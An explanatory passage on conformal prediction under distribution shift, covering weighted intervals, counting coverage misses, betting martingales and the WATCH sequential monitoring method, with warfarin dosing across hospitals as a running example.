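Discarding the older records gives the best guarantee here but leaves only 50 residuals. If the change had been slight, keeping the older records would have reduced coverage only slightly and made the intervals more consistent. The auditor can't calculate the gap because it depends on the size of the change, which she doesn't know. The gap is also a worst case, and the actual loss of coverage is usually smaller.

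Fixed weights don't help with covariate shift between two hospitals. All the training points come from the first hospital, so they have the same $d_i$, and moving weight between them leaves the gap unchanged. In the example where the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 50%, $d_i$ is 0.3, and the guaranteed coverage at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 50%. JAW guarantees 80% there because its weights depend on each patient's age.

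JAW is the better choice when only the mix of inputs has changed and the auditor knows the likelihood ratio between test and training inputs. Fixed weights are better when the relation between inputs and outcomes drifts over time and she has labelled records from recent patients.

### Counting misses

If the intervals cover 90% of patients at the second hospital, a sample of 500 labelled patients should contain about 50 misses, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 6.7$. In the gene example, where coverage is 74%, the expected number of misses is 132, which is 12 standard deviations above 50.

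Smaller losses of coverage are also detectable. A sample has 64 or more misses only about one time in 40 if coverage is 90%, but more than 90% of the time if coverage has fallen to 85%.

A high count shows that these particular intervals cover too few patients, but it doesn't show that anything has changed, because coverage also varies between training sets. JAW's standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points with a neural network on the airfoil data equals 16 misses per 500 patients. Combined with the 6.7 from sampling, the standard deviation is about 17, so a count of 66 could come from an unlucky training set. For JAW at $\alpha = 0.1$, even 100 misses would be consistent with the formal guarantee.

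To look for the cause, the auditor can compare errors among patients with similar inputs, because covariate shift alone doesn't change how large those errors tend to be. If patients of the same age, weight and kidney function have much larger errors at the second hospital than held-out patients had at the first, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed. If the errors match within every group but the total is too high, she should suspect the weights. The groups have to be narrow, because patients within a broad group may still differ between the hospitals, so the comparison needs many labels.

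The labelled patients must also be representative. If a hospital records a final dose only for patients who stay long enough to reach a stable one, the count gives little information about those who leave early.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

Suppose a hospital keeps checking its intervals by counting misses in a new sample of 500 patients every month, and raises an alarm at 64 or more. Even if coverage is exactly 90%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 26%. If the hospital instead updates a single running total after each patient and applies an ordinary significance test every time, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

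Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. She doubles it after each miss and multiplies it by $8/9$ after each covered outcome. If the probability of a miss is 10%, the average factor is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 8/9 = 1$, so she can't expect to gain. Such a process, whose expected next value equals its current one, is a *martingale*. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the probability of her money ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. She can therefore check the total after every patient and raise an alarm if it reaches 100.

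If the true miss rate is 26%, as in the gene example, her money grows by about 10% per patient on average and reaches 100 units after about 48 patients. If the miss rate is 20%, this takes about 104 patients.

### Monitoring with WATCH

This simple bet ignores by how much an interval misses, and it can't distinguish covariate shift from other changes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a sequential test that does more. It uses a model trained on separate data and works as follows:

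1. When a new outcome arrives, compute the model's error and its *p-value*, which is the weighted share of errors that are larger, with random tie-breaking. An unusually large error has a small p-value.
2. Multiply the money by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. With $\epsilon = -1$, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. The betting strategy spreads the money over the three options and moves it between them.
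3. Raise an alarm when the money has grown by a chosen factor $c$.

If $P_{Y|X}$ hasn't changed and the weights are right, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the money is a martingale, which Prinster and colleagues call a *weighted conformal test martingale*. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $1/c$. An alarm is evidence of a change, but the change may be harmless, because the strategy can also profit when errors become unusually small.

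A second martingale looks only at the inputs. When its value passes a threshold, WATCH starts to estimate likelihood-ratio weights with a classifier and updates them as patients arrive. The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Large | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights have corrected |
| Large | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
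| Small | Alarm | Change in the outcome given the inputs |

The middle row is ambiguous. If the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together, both martingales should grow, and a reader using the table would attribute this to the inputs alone. Both may well change for warfarin between Seoul and the United States.

### A corrected theorem and a frozen comparison set

The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out a condition that the theorem on independent p-values needs. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while revising the paper in 2026, by using Claude Opus 5, an AI model, to review the theory. They added a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform on its own but the third depends on the second. The corrected theorem requires *bag sufficiency*, meaning that a new point may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent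 data under covariate shift always meet this condition, so the correction doesn't affect the main use of WATCH.

The false-alarm bound still doesn't strictly apply to WATCH as tested. The theorem's p-values compare each new point with all the earlier ones, but to save computation, WATCH stops adding points to the comparison set once it begins to adapt. If that frozen set contains unusually small errors, later patients look slightly unusual, and the betting strategy can keep winning as a result. The effect is small when the set is large and monitoring is brief, but it grows over time. The bound also assumes exact weights, while WATCH estimates them.

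### How quickly WATCH detects a change

Prinster and colleagues first tested whether WATCH avoids unnecessary alarms. They used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers health care use and costs in the United States, and introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 test points. The coverage of unweighted intervals, averaged over 200 runs, rose after the shift, but an unweighted martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at the target and raised no alarm.

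In tests where some images had altered brightness, the unweighted martingale raised an alarm when more than half of the images were unaltered and the rest were only slightly changed. WATCH raised no alarm in that case, but it did when only 30% of the images were unaltered and the changes were severe. These results are averages over only five runs.

The WATCH paper compares WATCH with methods that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2021, which track the miss rate directly. It reports how many test points each method needed to detect a change in the outcome given the inputs. The "anytime" methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The "scheduled" methods allow false alarms, but on average no more than one per 20,000 points.

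| Dataset | WATCH, anytime | Miss rate, anytime | WATCH, scheduled | Miss rate, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductivity | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast in the anytime comparison. In the scheduled comparison, it had a clear advantage only on the superconductivity data. The comparison somewhat favours WATCH, because it responds to any change in the errors, while the other methods respond only to evidence that too many intervals miss the true outcome.

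The weights did not speed up detection. An unweighted martingale needed 115, 192 and 170 points in the anytime setting, almost the same as WATCH, so the benefit of weighting is fewer alarms about harmless shifts.

These counts include only points with known outcomes. A hospital that starts ten patients a week on warfarin, and learns the right dose for all of them, would take roughly three to four months to detect changes like these.
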